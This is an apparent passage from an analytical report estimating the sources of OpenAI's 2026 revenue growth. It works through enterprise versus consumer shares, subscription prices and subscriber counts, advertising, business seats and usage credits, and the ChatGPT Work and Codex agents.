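If consumer and enterprise revenue were equal in July, enterprise accounted for 73% of that month's increase. With June's total set at 100, July's was 120, or 60 for each side. Enterprise revenue had grown 32%, so it was 60 / 1.32 = 45.5 in June, and consumer revenue was the other 54.5. Enterprise therefore added 14.5 of the 20 points, while consumer revenue grew 10%, from 54.5 to 60.

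If the $40 billion run rate was July's, June's was $33.3 billion. In that case, between the end of 2025 and June, enterprise revenue rose from $8.6 billion to $15.2 billion, and consumer revenue rose from $12.8 billion to $18.2 billion. Enterprise accounted for about 55% of that growth and consumers for about 45%, a much more even split than in July.

But June's run rate was probably lower. According to a Wallstreetcn headline on 20 August, Friar told staff that annualised revenue had already grown 35% in the third quarter. If it had reached $40 billion by then, it was $29.6 billion at the end of June, which is close to the $29 billion implied by OpenAI's later figures for September.

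July's split is uncertain too. The table shows the results for three possible enterprise shares and both estimates for June, all of them calculated.

| Enterprise share of revenue in July | Enterprise share of July's gain | Consumer growth in July | Enterprise share of the gain from January to June, if June was $33.3 billion | The same, if June was $29.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 65% | 12% | 43% | 43% |
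| 50% | 73% | 10% | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 80% | 8% | 68% | 76% |

The 45% row fits the other evidence best. It puts enterprise at 41% of revenue in June, not far above its 37% average for the second quarter. An even split in July would require an enterprise share of 45% in June, which would mean the share jumped sharply within the second quarter. A 55% share in July would mean that consumer and enterprise revenue were already equal in June, which the quarterly figures rule out.

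On that reading, the run rate rose by about $8.2 billion from January to June, with $3.5 billion from enterprise and $4.7 billion from consumers. It then rose by $10.4 billion between the end of June and mid-August, with $7.9 billion, or 76%, from enterprise and $2.5 billion from consumers. Businesses clearly led only in this later period. The first-half estimate is less reliable because it depends on small differences between rounded shares.

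Most of the increase in business spending came within about six weeks, which helps narrow down its causes. If corporate subscriptions had grown steadily since January, the enterprise share would have risen earlier in the year.

### The Axios report of 29 September

In the Axios story that put the run rate at almost $70 billion, Mills reported that revenue from businesses had grown more than 100% since the start of July, compared with more than 70% for the company as a whole. Mills also reported that consumers had added more revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025.

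The total didn't match figures that were already public. A run rate of $70 billion after growth of 70% implies about $41 billion at the beginning of July, but Bloomberg's August figure and July's growth together imply no more than about $33 billion.

The corrected September figure of about $50 billion resolves the conflict, because 70% growth would then have started from about $29 billion. OpenAI confirmed the September level to investors in November, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). So the growth rates Axios obtained were probably right, and only the dollar amount was wrong.

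If the extra $20 billion was partners' sales counted in full, as Mills later reported, all of it came from businesses. Adding it to an enterprise run rate of about $25 billion would raise the enterprise share in September from half to 64%. An investor comparing OpenAI with Anthropic on that basis would find OpenAI much more dependent on businesses than Friar's even split suggests.

However, $20 billion is a lot for OpenAI to have had in partner sales by September. According to GameBusiness.jp, Friar said in November that OpenAI's Microsoft contract had held back sales through other cloud companies, and she described those sales as a source of growth for 2027. The figure is easier to explain if it included Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI's models. If it was instead an investor's miscalculation, Friar's even split needs no adjustment.

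The claim about consumers is harder to confirm. It can't refer to recognised revenue. Consumer revenue rose by only $0.8 billion from the second quarter to the third, whereas OpenAI's total revenue rose by more than $9 billion in 2025, when consumers were the larger part of the business.

The claim could be true of run rates. OpenAI's whole run rate at the end of 2024 was about $6 billion, and its consumer run rate a year later was $12.8 billion, so consumers added at least $6.8 billion during 2025. If they made up 70% of revenue at the end of 2024, they added $8.6 billion. For the third quarter of 2026, the estimate starts from the 45% row above, which assumes a consumer run rate of $17.5 billion in June. If enterprise revenue then doubled from $12.1 billion to $24.2 billion, consumers accounted for the remaining $25.8 billion of September's $50 billion, an increase of $8.3 billion. Because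 enterprise revenue *more* than doubled, the actual consumer increase was smaller.

The estimated additions from consumers and businesses are so close that either could be larger. If the total were the uncorrected $70 billion, consumers would have added about $12 billion in the third quarter and the claim would easily hold, so the claim may have come from the same inflated figures. Even by the lower estimate, consumer revenue was growing quickly at the end of the summer. Businesses overtook consumers because they increased their spending faster, and there is no sign that people were leaving ChatGPT in large numbers.

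### From October to December

Growth then stopped on both sides. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its target, according to Wall Street Journal reporting (cited in Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). That implies a target of around $62 billion. Both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November, and the Journal's sources blamed the weak reception of its new model, GPT-6.2 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*).

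No source gives separate consumer and enterprise figures for those months. Brockman said in November that most revenue came from business customers. This is consistent with Friar's even split if enterprise had slightly more than half. It is also consistent with enterprise revenue starting the third quarter below consumer revenue and finishing above it.

According to Landymore, OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by adding its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage-based sales, based on recent usage. More of its business revenue depends on usage, so a few weeks of heavy use can raise the enterprise run rate much more than the consumer one.

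This could have exaggerated the enterprise lead in August, when businesses were trying new models and agents. If so, the effect was small. OpenAI booked about as much revenue from businesses as from consumers over the whole third quarter, and its total run rate did not fall when growth stopped in the autumn.

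## Consumer subscriptions and advertising

Consumer revenue rose from about $12.8 billion a year at the end of 2025 to between $18 billion and $20 billion in mid-August 2026, mainly because more people paid for ChatGPT. The average subscriber brought in about $23 a month at the start of the period and probably about the same at the end. Advertising revenue grew from nothing to almost $1 billion a year, roughly 5% of OpenAI's total revenue increase.

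### Plans and prices for individuals

OpenAI entered 2026 with three paid plans for individuals and split the most expensive one in two in April.

| Plan | US price per month | Position up to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Some users see advertising from February |
| Go | $8 | On sale worldwide from January; some users see advertising from February |
| Plus | $20 | Price unchanged |
| Pro, lower tier | $100 | New on 9 April |
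| Pro, upper tier | $200 | Price unchanged |

According to Sacra's company profile, *OpenAI*, Go began in India, and OpenAI extended it to the rest of the world in January 2026. It costs about $5 a month in India and some other countries. 张 (2026) points out in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that Plus has cost $20 a month since February 2023. The growth in consumer revenue therefore didn't come from a price increase on OpenAI's main plan.

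The $100 tier was OpenAI's answer to Anthropic's plan at the same price, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026). Heavy users, especially developers, had been asking for a plan between $20 and $200, and the two Pro tiers differ only in how much use they allow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan for heavy users*. The lower tier includes five times as much Codex use as Plus, and OpenAI doubled that allowance until the end of May.

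Subscribers can also spend more than the plan price by buying credits from OpenAI for usage beyond what their plan includes. Some can set their account to buy more credits automatically when the balance runs low.

OpenAI stopped selling the $200 Pro tier in September, reopened it on 29 September and had added a $500 tier by October, according to Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro* (2026). These changes came too late to affect the August run rate.

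### What the average subscriber paid

The calculation for subscriptions is:

annual subscription revenue = paying subscribers × average monthly price × 12

OpenAI doesn't publish its average subscription price, but it can be estimated from figures in the company's 31 March funding announcement. OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month, with more than 40% of it from enterprise, and more than 50 million subscribers.

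1. Revenue of $2 billion a month is $24 billion a year.
2. Consumers supplied about 60% of that, or $14.4 billion.
3. Divided among 50 million subscribers, that is $288 each per year.
4. Divided by 12, it is $24 a month.

The true average was probably a little lower, because the figures for subscribers ("more than 50 million") and enterprise share of revenue ("more than 40%") are both minimums. Zitron's *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* cites The Information's count of 55 million paying customers at the end of March, which gives an average of about $22.

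The 50 million excludes business seats. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (27 February 2026) lists more than 50 million "consumer subscribers" separately from more than 9 million paying business users. If the 50 million included those business users, only 41 million consumers would have been paying, and the average would have been about $29.

The same calculation for the end of 2025 gives almost $23 a month, from consumer revenue of $12.8 billion and The Information's count of 47 million paying customers. List prices give a similar average of $21 a month, based on about 3 million Go subscribers, 45 million on Plus and half a million on Pro. Those subscriber numbers are inferred from growth rates in a forecast that OpenAI made at the start of 2026, which The Information also obtained. Credits and rounding in Friar's 60-40 split could each account for some of the $2 difference.

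Nearly everyone in that estimate is on Plus, so the average subscriber pays about $20 a month. The half a million Pro subscribers are about 1% of the total but account for about a tenth of the revenue.

### More subscribers or dearer plans

By mid-August, consumer revenue was about $20 billion if it equaled business revenue, or $18 billion if consumers supplied 45% of the total. The table shows the average price OpenAI would have had to charge to reach each amount with different numbers of subscribers.

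| Paying subscribers | Average monthly price for $18 billion | Average monthly price for $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 47 million (end of 2025) | $31.90 | $35.50 |
| 55 million (end of March 2026) | $27.30 | $30.30 |
| 65 million | $23.10 | $25.60 |
| 75 million | $20.00 | $22.20 |

If OpenAI counts advertising as consumer revenue, subscriptions had to bring in up to $1 billion less, which lowers each price by $1 to $2.

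Upgrades to more expensive plans are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A person who moves from Plus to the $100 tier adds $80 a month, as much as four new Plus subscribers. With 55 million subscribers, OpenAI would have needed about 3 million such upgrades to reach $18 billion and about 5 million to reach $20 billion. It had forecast only about 1 million Pro subscribers by the end of 2026. That forecast predates the $100 tier, so the actual number may have been higher, but it would have had to reach several times the forecast within about four months.

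OpenAI forecast a sharp drop in the average subscription price. It expected Go to grow to 112 million subscribers by the end of the year and Plus to shrink by 80%, to about 9 million, as people moved to the cheaper plan. Go would then have 92% of all subscribers, up from 7% in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026). At list prices, subscriptions would bring in between $11 billion and $15 billion a year, depending on how many Go subscribers pay $5 a month rather than $8. The average subscriber would pay between $8 and $10 a month.

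Consumer revenue in August was well above that range even without advertising, so the mass move from Plus to Go can't have happened by then. On 20 August, 张 also described Plus as still by far the main plan, with too few people on the expensive tiers to raise the average much. 张 saw this as a weakness because it left consumer growth dependent on finding more Plus customers.

No public subscriber count exists for August, so the number has to come from the counts on either side.

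| Date | Paying subscribers | Who is counted | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 35 million | Plus and Pro | Reuters |
| End of 2025 | 47 million | Paying ChatGPT customers | Zitron |
| Late February 2026 | More than 50 million | Consumers only | OpenAI |
| End of March 2026 | 55 million | Paying ChatGPT customers | Zitron |
| Early December 2026 | More than 100 million | Consumers and businesses | Kowalski; Faisal |

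The July 2025 figure comes from Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). Kowalski (2026) warns in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* that the latest figure, which appears to be double February's, includes business plans as well as consumer ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, OpenAI hasn't said how the total splits between the two or whether it includes education accounts.

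If the December total included between 9 million business seats, as in February, and 20 million, then 80 million to 91 million consumers were paying. OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was $50 billion, about half of it from consumers. Subtracting $1 billion for advertising leaves up to $24 billion from subscriptions, or $22 to $25 a month per subscriber. The average was almost $23 a year earlier, so it had hardly changed while the number of subscribers rose by at least 70%.

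If the average was also about $23 in August, OpenAI had 62 million to 70 million consumer subscribers, after allowing for advertising. That range is plausible, because a straight line from 55 million in March to the December estimates gives 69 million to 75 million in mid-August, and the August number would be lower if growth was faster in the autumn. Some people moved to Pro and others took Go, but their effects on the average seem to have roughly cancelled out.

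Spending in the ChatGPT mobile app, which is only part of consumer revenue, also appears to have grown. Estimates by the analytics company Appfigures suggest that it rose from about $230 million a month in the last five months of 2025 to about $325 million a month from January to April 2026. People spent $2.5 billion in the app in 2025, including $1.35 billion in the first seven months, according to Appfigures estimates in PYMNTS's *Consumers Spent $2.5 Billion in ChatGPT Mobile App in 2025*. Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* puts spending in the first four months of 2026 at $1.3 billion.

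That jump of nearly a third fits OpenAI's claim in February that January and February would be its best months yet for new subscribers. Spending then levelled off. Lifetime spending in the app rose from $3 billion in mid-December to $5 billion in June, when Appfigures published *ChatGPT Is the Fastest App to Hit $5 Billion on Mobile*. That is an average of about $330 million a month.

Total consumer revenue kept rising in the spring, from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to around $4 billion in the second. The increase must have come mostly from web subscriptions, which app-store estimates leave out. Someone who wants a Pro plan for programming would probably buy it on a computer, so upgrades may have contributed more to growth in the spring than over the whole year. The app figures end too early to help explain the faster growth in July.

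### Why revenue grew faster than users

Several reports in the first half of 2026 suggested that ChatGPT had stopped growing, but the figures Zitron cited don't show this on their own. He wrote that user growth had "stalled" because ChatGPT had 920 million weekly users in February but averaged only 905 million over the first quarter. The average would be 905 million if ChatGPT had 875 million weekly users in January and 920 million in both February and March.

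User growth had slowed, though. OpenAI had expected to reach a billion weekly users in 2025. It did not announce a billion active users until 31 July 2026, and that count included Codex and ChatGPT Work as well as ChatGPT, CTV News reported. Even with the additional products, the total was only 9% higher than in February.

After reports that OpenAI had missed internal targets, Friar said in an interview on 30 April that the company saw "a vertical wall of demand" and was beating its plan "at the highest level", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026). She also conceded that it hadn't hit every target, and OpenAI declined to give revenue numbers. Revenue then grew 18% in the second quarter but didn't accelerate sharply until July.

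Slow growth in users and fast growth in consumer revenue are compatible because most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. The subscription calculation can start from users instead of subscribers:

annual subscription revenue = weekly users × share who pay × average monthly price × 12

At the end of March, 55 million of about 905 million weekly users, or 6.1%, were paying. At $23 a month each, they brought in about $15 billion a year. To bring in $19 billion from a billion users at the same price, OpenAI needed 6.9% of them to pay. Users would have grown by about 10% and subscription revenue by about 26%. The rise of less than one percentage point in the share who pay would account for more of that revenue growth than the increase in users.

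That share had already been rising. It was 2.6% in February 2025, according to Zitron, and about 5% in July, according to Reuters. Zitron thought cheap Go plans explained much of the improvement. He added that OpenAI had given Indian users a free year of Go in late 2025, but he couldn't say whether the total included those users. It probably didn't, since OpenAI's forecast implies only about 3 million Go subscribers at the end of 2025, too few for a giveaway across India.

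People also tend to use ChatGPT more the longer they have it. Six months after joining, users send about 50% more messages a day, according to OpenAI figures quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*. Heavier users are more likely to reach their plan's limits, and then they have to wait, upgrade or buy credits. Upgrades and credit purchases increase OpenAI's revenue even if it gains no new users.

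Warnings about weak demand have been wrong before. In October 2025, Deutsche Bank analysts reported that spending on ChatGPT had flattened in five large European countries (Fortune, 2025). Their payment data covered countries with about 15% of ChatGPT's users. But OpenAI ended the year with 47 million subscribers, 12 million more than in July.

Competition doesn't seem to have taken much of ChatGPT's audience either. According to data from the research company Sensor Tower in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*, Americans who installed Anthropic's Claude app in early 2026 spent 5% less time on ChatGPT the following month, so most were evidently using both.

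The summer's pattern reversed in the autumn. According to Sacra, OpenAI product executive Adam Fry said on 2 November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months earlier. But OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as at the end of September. Both periods suggest that user numbers are a poor guide to revenue over a few months.

### How advertising in ChatGPT works

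OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads on some American users, and the tests began in February. The ads go to people on the free and Go plans. They appear below ChatGPT's answer and are labeled as sponsored, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. OpenAI doesn't show them to users it believes are under 18, or next to conversations on sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

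OpenAI's system picks an ad to suit the conversation. Someone planning a renovation might see one for a builder or a paint company. In some countries, if the user's settings allow it, the system also uses their past ChatGPT activity. OpenAI says that ads don't affect the answers and that advertisers can't read private conversations.

At first OpenAI sold ads mainly to large companies, which had to commit at least $200,000 to join the trial. It later dropped the minimum and in May introduced Ads Manager, a self-service tool that smaller businesses can use. In April it had also begun selling some ads by the click, partly because advertisers had complained about how little they could learn about results, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. Advertisers can also have the system aim for an outcome such as a sale. By the end of August, most campaigns used one of these two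 methods.

Advertising revenue grew quickly from a very small base.

| Date | Annualised advertising revenue |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | None |
| Late March 2026 | More than $100 million |
| Mid-August 2026 | Approaching $1 billion |
| 31 August 2026 | $1 billion |

An OpenAI spokesman gave the March figure less than two months into the trial, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports the August milestone and says that ChatGPT has ads in more than 40 countries and tens of thousands of advertisers.

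If OpenAI's advertising run rate rose from $100 million to $1 billion between the end of March and the end of August, ads brought in only $160 million to $230 million over those five months, depending on how much of the growth came late. To meet its 2026 ad revenue target of $2.5 billion, OpenAI would have needed an average run rate of almost $7 billion from September to December. Nate Elliot, an analyst at EMARKETER, called the target "all but impossible".

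### How much advertising added

OpenAI had no advertising revenue at the end of 2025, so all of its ad revenue by August 2026 counts as growth. Its ad run rate was a little below $1 billion in mid-August, about 5% of the $18.6 billion increase in its total run rate. If OpenAI counts ads as consumer revenue, they accounted for between a seventh and a fifth of the consumer increase.

Bloomberg's sources named advertising as a driver of growth, alongside coding software and subscriptions. Ads did add revenue, and they were growing faster than almost anything else OpenAI sold, but consumer subscriptions added several times as much over the same period, roughly $4 billion to $6 billion a year.

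The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* attributes OpenAI's growth in the first quarter to Codex, enterprise sales and early ad tests, but the ad tests contributed little. They had reached a run rate of just over $100 million by late March, after about six weeks, so they can't have brought in much more than $10 million of the quarter's $5.7 billion in revenue.

Companies preparing to sell shares also have a reason to mention a new line of business early, because investors may value it for what it could earn later. OpenAI's August post presents advertising as part of a "diversified business model". OpenAI has aimed for $100 billion a year from ads by 2030, while EMARKETER expects American advertisers to spend $5.4 billion on ads across all AI chatbots that year.

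Advertising could also affect subscriptions, although no public figures measure this. Ads help pay for the free version, where many future subscribers first try ChatGPT. They also make it easier for OpenAI to promote Go, which could draw people away from Plus. In the United States, a subscriber who moves from Plus to Go pays $144 less a year. At a run rate of $1 billion, ads brought in about $1 a year for each of OpenAI's billion weekly users. The average is higher among people who see ads, but in August it was probably far too low to make up for the lost subscription revenue.

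## Business and enterprise plans

Business customers added about $11 billion to OpenAI's run rate between the end of 2025 and mid-August 2026, but new seats on ChatGPT's business plans probably accounted for only $1 billion to $4 billion of that. Most of the rest came from usage charges, which companies pay on top of their seats or through the API. A company can cut its usage much faster than its seats, and by August Friar was telling shareholders that customers had begun to watch their usage costs.

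### How companies buy ChatGPT

Companies can buy ChatGPT Business online with a card, but they negotiate ChatGPT Enterprise contracts with OpenAI's sales staff. The Business prices below come from OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. OpenAI doesn't publish Enterprise prices, so those figures come from Inference Research's *ChatGPT Enterprise Pricing 2026* (2026), a guide by a company that sells AI services. Large customers may well pay less than these figures.

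| | ChatGPT Business | ChatGPT Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price per seat | $20 if paid yearly, $25 if paid monthly | About $60 (estimate) |
| Smallest purchase | 1 seat | 150 seats (estimate) |
| Commitment | A month or a year | A year (estimate) |
| Heavy use, such as agents | Each seat includes an allowance, and the company can buy credits to go beyond it | The company buys a shared pool of credits or, under some contracts, pays for tokens in dollars |

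On 2 April OpenAI cut the annual-plan price of a Business seat from $25 a month to $20, as it announced in *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026). Every million seats that renewed at the new price brought in $60 million a year less. OpenAI later added a $100 Premium seat with a larger allowance, but *Premium seats are coming to ChatGPT Business* (2026) dates its release to 25 August, too late to affect the $40 billion.

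Seat revenue rises more easily than it falls. A company on an annual Business plan can add seats at any time but can drop them only at renewal. Enterprise customers can usually add users before paying for them. Every three months, OpenAI compares the number of users with the number in the contract and bills the difference.

### How a bill grows without new seats

Ordinary chat doesn't use credits, but agents and some of the more powerful models do. Workspace agents, which employees build and share to carry out multi-step tasks, were free until 6 May and used credits after that, according to *ChatGPT workspace agents launch for business teams* (James, 2026).

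A credit was worth about 4 cents in late August. OpenAI charges 100 credits per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fortune (2026) gives the API price for the same tokens as $4. The example below uses the 4-cent value for an imaginary company with 100 employees on the annual Business plan.

1. The company pays for 100 seats at $20, or $2,000 a month.
2. Twenty employees start giving work to agents. Each runs 200 tasks a month beyond the seat's allowance, at 15 credits a task.
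3. That is 3,000 credits, or $120, for each of the 20 employees, and $2,400 in total.
4. The monthly bill rises from $2,000 to $4,400, which adds $28,800 to OpenAI's run rate.

OpenAI would have had to sell the company 120 more seats to earn the same amount from subscriptions. The usage in the example isn't extreme. A typical workspace agent task uses 5 to 25 credits, and OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer per month.

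Enterprise bills can grow without anyone deciding to spend more. According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, when a customer with credit-based billing uses up its credit pool, its employees can keep working by default, and OpenAI may bill the customer for the extra usage. The customer has to set a limit to prevent this.

Usage revenue can also fall even if employees do the same amount of work. By early November, OpenAI was charging half as many credits per token for a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. If the 20 employees had switched to it and used the same number of tokens, their usage charges would have fallen from $2,400 to $1,200.

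### What new seats can have added

OpenAI publishes customer and seat counts irregularly, and it doesn't appear to have given a seat count for August.

| Date | Businesses | Seats or paying business users |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | | About 5 million |
| November 2025 | More than 1 million | More than 7 million |
| December 2025 | | More than 7 million |
| Late February 2026 | | More than 9 million |
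| 2 April 2026 | | More than 9 million |
| 13 August 2026 | More than 2 million | |

When it announced a new chief revenue officer in August 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its products reached more than two million businesses, twice as many as a year earlier. It had announced its first million in November 2025, so much of the doubling may have happened in 2026. However, the two counts may not cover the same thing. The November count was of organisations that actively paid OpenAI, including those that bought only API access, whereas the businesses its products "reach" are not necessarily all paying customers. Both counts also include each business once, whether it has one seat or thousands.

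Seats are a better guide to subscription revenue. They rose from 7 million in early November to 9 million in late February, or about half a million a month. At that pace, there would have been about 12 million by mid-August, up to 5 million more than at the end of 2025. The increase would have been only about 2 million if sales stopped after February, and about 7 million if seats doubled as the number of businesses did.

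The split between Business and Enterprise seats isn't public either, so the table uses three assumed prices: $20 if every new seat was on the Business plan, $60 if all were on Enterprise, and $40 for an even mix.

| Seats added since the end of 2025 | Added run rate at $20 a month | At $40 a month | At $60 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 5 million | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.6 billion |
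| 7 million | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.0 billion |

The middle estimate, $2.4 billion, is about a fifth of the increase from business customers. The mix could have been shifting towards the more expensive plan, since OpenAI said the number of Enterprise seats had grown about ninefold in the year to December 2025. But even 7 million new seats at the full $60 would account for less than half of the increase.

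July's growth is even harder to explain by new seats. Enterprise revenue grew 32% that month, which would have added about $4 billion to the run rate if June's was $12 billion, as estimated. To get that increase from seats alone at $40 a month each, OpenAI would have needed to add about 8 million in July, more than the roughly 7 million it had at the end of 2025.

### What card data show

Ramp, a US company that provides payment cards and expense software, publishes a monthly estimate of how many US businesses pay for AI. Willison (2026) puts Ramp's sample at about 70,000 companies. Ramp also sells a tool for managing AI spending, so it has some interest in drawing attention to high AI bills, but unlike OpenAI, it has no reason to exaggerate OpenAI's sales.

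Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 39.7% of businesses in the index paid OpenAI in July, up 0.23 percentage points from June. That is an increase of about 0.6% in the number of customers, while OpenAI's business revenue grew by almost a third that month. Unless OpenAI gained more customers abroad or among companies that don't use Ramp, nearly all of July's revenue growth came from companies that were already paying.

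Ramp's figures are less useful for the whole period because Ramp probably revised the series between April and July. OpenAI's share was 36.8% in December 2025, according to a report reposted by 1001rss, and 32.3% in April, when Anthropic overtook it, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). To reach July's level, OpenAI would have had to gain more than seven points in three months, but Ramp describes its adoption as slowing.

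AI spending is also very uneven. In July the median business spent $11.95 per employee on AI from all suppliers, while the top 10% spent $650 and the top 1% about $7,400. A few heavy users can therefore change total spending far more than thousands of new customers who spend typical amounts.

### ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that runs on GPT-5.6, on 9 July, the same day that model was introduced. A user describes a result, such as a budget analysis or a campaign brief. The agent breaks the job into steps, collects information from connected services such as Slack and Google Drive, and produces a spreadsheet, presentation, document or small web application. It can work for hours and repeat a task on a schedule. On a desktop computer, it can also operate other programs.

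ChatGPT Work has no price of its own. Each task uses part of the plan's allowance, longer and more complex tasks use more, and many customers can buy credits when it runs out. The Decoder reported that Codex, workspace agents and ChatGPT for Excel draw on the same allowance. Companies can spend credits on any of these products, so even an exact figure for credit sales wouldn't show how much ChatGPT Work earned.

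Individuals can also use ChatGPT Work, although OpenAI's executives present it as a product for businesses. OpenAI released it first to Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers, then to Plus and Business customers within days, and people on the free plan can use it in the desktop app. Some of its revenue therefore counts as consumer revenue.

By 21 July, ChatGPT Work and Codex together had 10 million weekly users, according to OpenAI figures in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). At the launch, OpenAI had said that Codex alone had more than 5 million. Use of the two agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after GPT-5.6 was released.

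These figures are weak evidence of revenue. They include people on free plans, and OpenAI had just merged the Codex app into the main ChatGPT desktop app, where many more people would see both agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also reset usage limits several times, which let customers do more without paying more.

If employers paid $150 a month for each business user of agents, the middle of OpenAI's range for Codex, July's growth of $4 billion a year would have required roughly 2.2 million additional users. That is close to half of the 5 million weekly users that the agents gained in July, many of whom were consumers or paid nothing. New users alone probably didn't bring in that much, and a good part of it likely came from API sales and from heavier use by companies that already had agents.

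### OpenAI's study of enterprise use

In August, OpenAI released its most detailed evidence on business customers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers organisations that joined ChatGPT Enterprise between January 2024 and March 2026. It counts messages, active users and output tokens (the text the models wrote). Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, which paid the other two, both academics, as contractors.

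Output tokens increased about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and almost fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025. If total use in June 2025 was 1, it grew by about 6, and the older customers' use grew by almost 3. Older customers therefore supplied about half of the growth, and newer customers supplied the rest.

Use was flat from October to December 2025 and then climbed steeply from January (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*). Growth sped up at the same time among old and new customers, so Chatterji and colleagues think something affecting all of them caused it, rather than the usual growth in use after a company joins.

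OpenAI's business revenue didn't speed up at the same time, probably because of how customers pay. Up to March, ordinary chat and related tools produced nearly all of the tokens, and a company pays little or nothing extra when its employees chat more. By June, Codex was producing 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). OpenAI could therefore charge by the token for much more of the usage, though most work hadn't necessarily moved to agents, which write far more text per task than a chatbot does. Revenue then jumped in July.

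Chatterji and colleagues also linked ChatGPT accounts to the financial records of American public companies. Companies with higher revenue per employee were slightly more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, but among adopters, revenue per employee had no statistically significant relationship with how heavily employees used it. The researchers tested four measures of use, including messages and tokens per employee, and allowed for industry, company size and assets.

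This result can't show whether using ChatGPT raised any company's revenue, because the revenue figures come from the year before the usage, as a correction to Forlini's article makes clear. The analysis tests whether companies that already earned more per employee went on to use ChatGPT more. It also covers fewer than 500 observations, and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest relationship.

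### The sales effort

OpenAI worked hard to sell to companies during these months, but no public evidence connects that work to a particular amount of revenue. RTÉ reported that OpenAI formed partnerships early in 2026 with four of the world's largest consulting firms to help customers move from trials to full use. In the spring, OpenAI named Goldman Sachs and State Farm among its new customers but didn't say how much they spent.

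The company also changed its chief revenue officer twice. Almost all of the doubling happened during Dresser's eight months in the job, and Brockman credited her with building the foundation of the enterprise business. But growth was modest for her first six months and rose sharply only when new models and agents arrived, which suggests the products mattered more than the sales organisation. Her successor, Dali Rajic, joined from the security company Wiz too late to affect the August figure.

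### Whether companies will keep spending

The best reason to expect the spending to last is that earlier customers increased their use of ChatGPT. Among organisations that had joined by June 2025, combined use had almost quadrupled by March 2026. Use had also spread well beyond programmers. Six months after an organisation joined, engineers and other technical staff made up, on average, only about 11% of its active users.

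But the growth is concentrated in a small group of customers. In June, the 10% of enterprise customers that used AI most produced 8.3 times as many tokens per active user as typical customers, up from 2.6 times in January. Use at typical companies had grown only 1.9 to 2.8 times in a year, depending on the industry, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. The heaviest users have the most to gain from cutting their bills, and public research has not yet proved that the expense pays for itself.

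Friar acknowledged at the August shareholder meeting that customers had moved from "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, to looking at "cost per unit of intelligence", The Next Web reported. She said OpenAI was responding with lower prices and a new model that was 54% more efficient at coding tasks done by agents. If that means the model does 54% more work per token, a customer would have to give it 54% more work for OpenAI to earn the same revenue, even if prices stayed the same.

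If Taylor was right that high bills were driving customers away from Claude Code, concern about cost had also helped OpenAI. But those customers could leave OpenAI for the same reason, and usage charges make leaving easy. In the example above, the company has to keep paying $2,000 a month for its seats until the contract ends, but it could immediately stop buying the $2,400 of credits.

The first outside sign that businesses were restraining their AI spending came in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* estimated that monthly AI spending per employee at the top 1% of businesses fell 9.7%, from a revised $7,976 to $7,205. Engineers' summer holidays may explain some of the fall, and the estimate covers few companies and includes spending on all AI suppliers. But prices were also falling, and some businesses had told Ramp that they were making cheaper models the default for their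 staff. OpenAI's business revenue nevertheless kept rising until the autumn.

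## Codex and the demand for coding agents

Codex, together with the newer ChatGPT Work, is the most likely cause of the jump in OpenAI's business revenue in July 2026, but it probably accounted for no more than half of the company's growth since the end of 2025. OpenAI hasn't published revenue for Codex, and the most specific figure available, just over $1 billion a year in January, was about 5% of the company's run rate at the time.

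### Why a coding agent uses so many tokens

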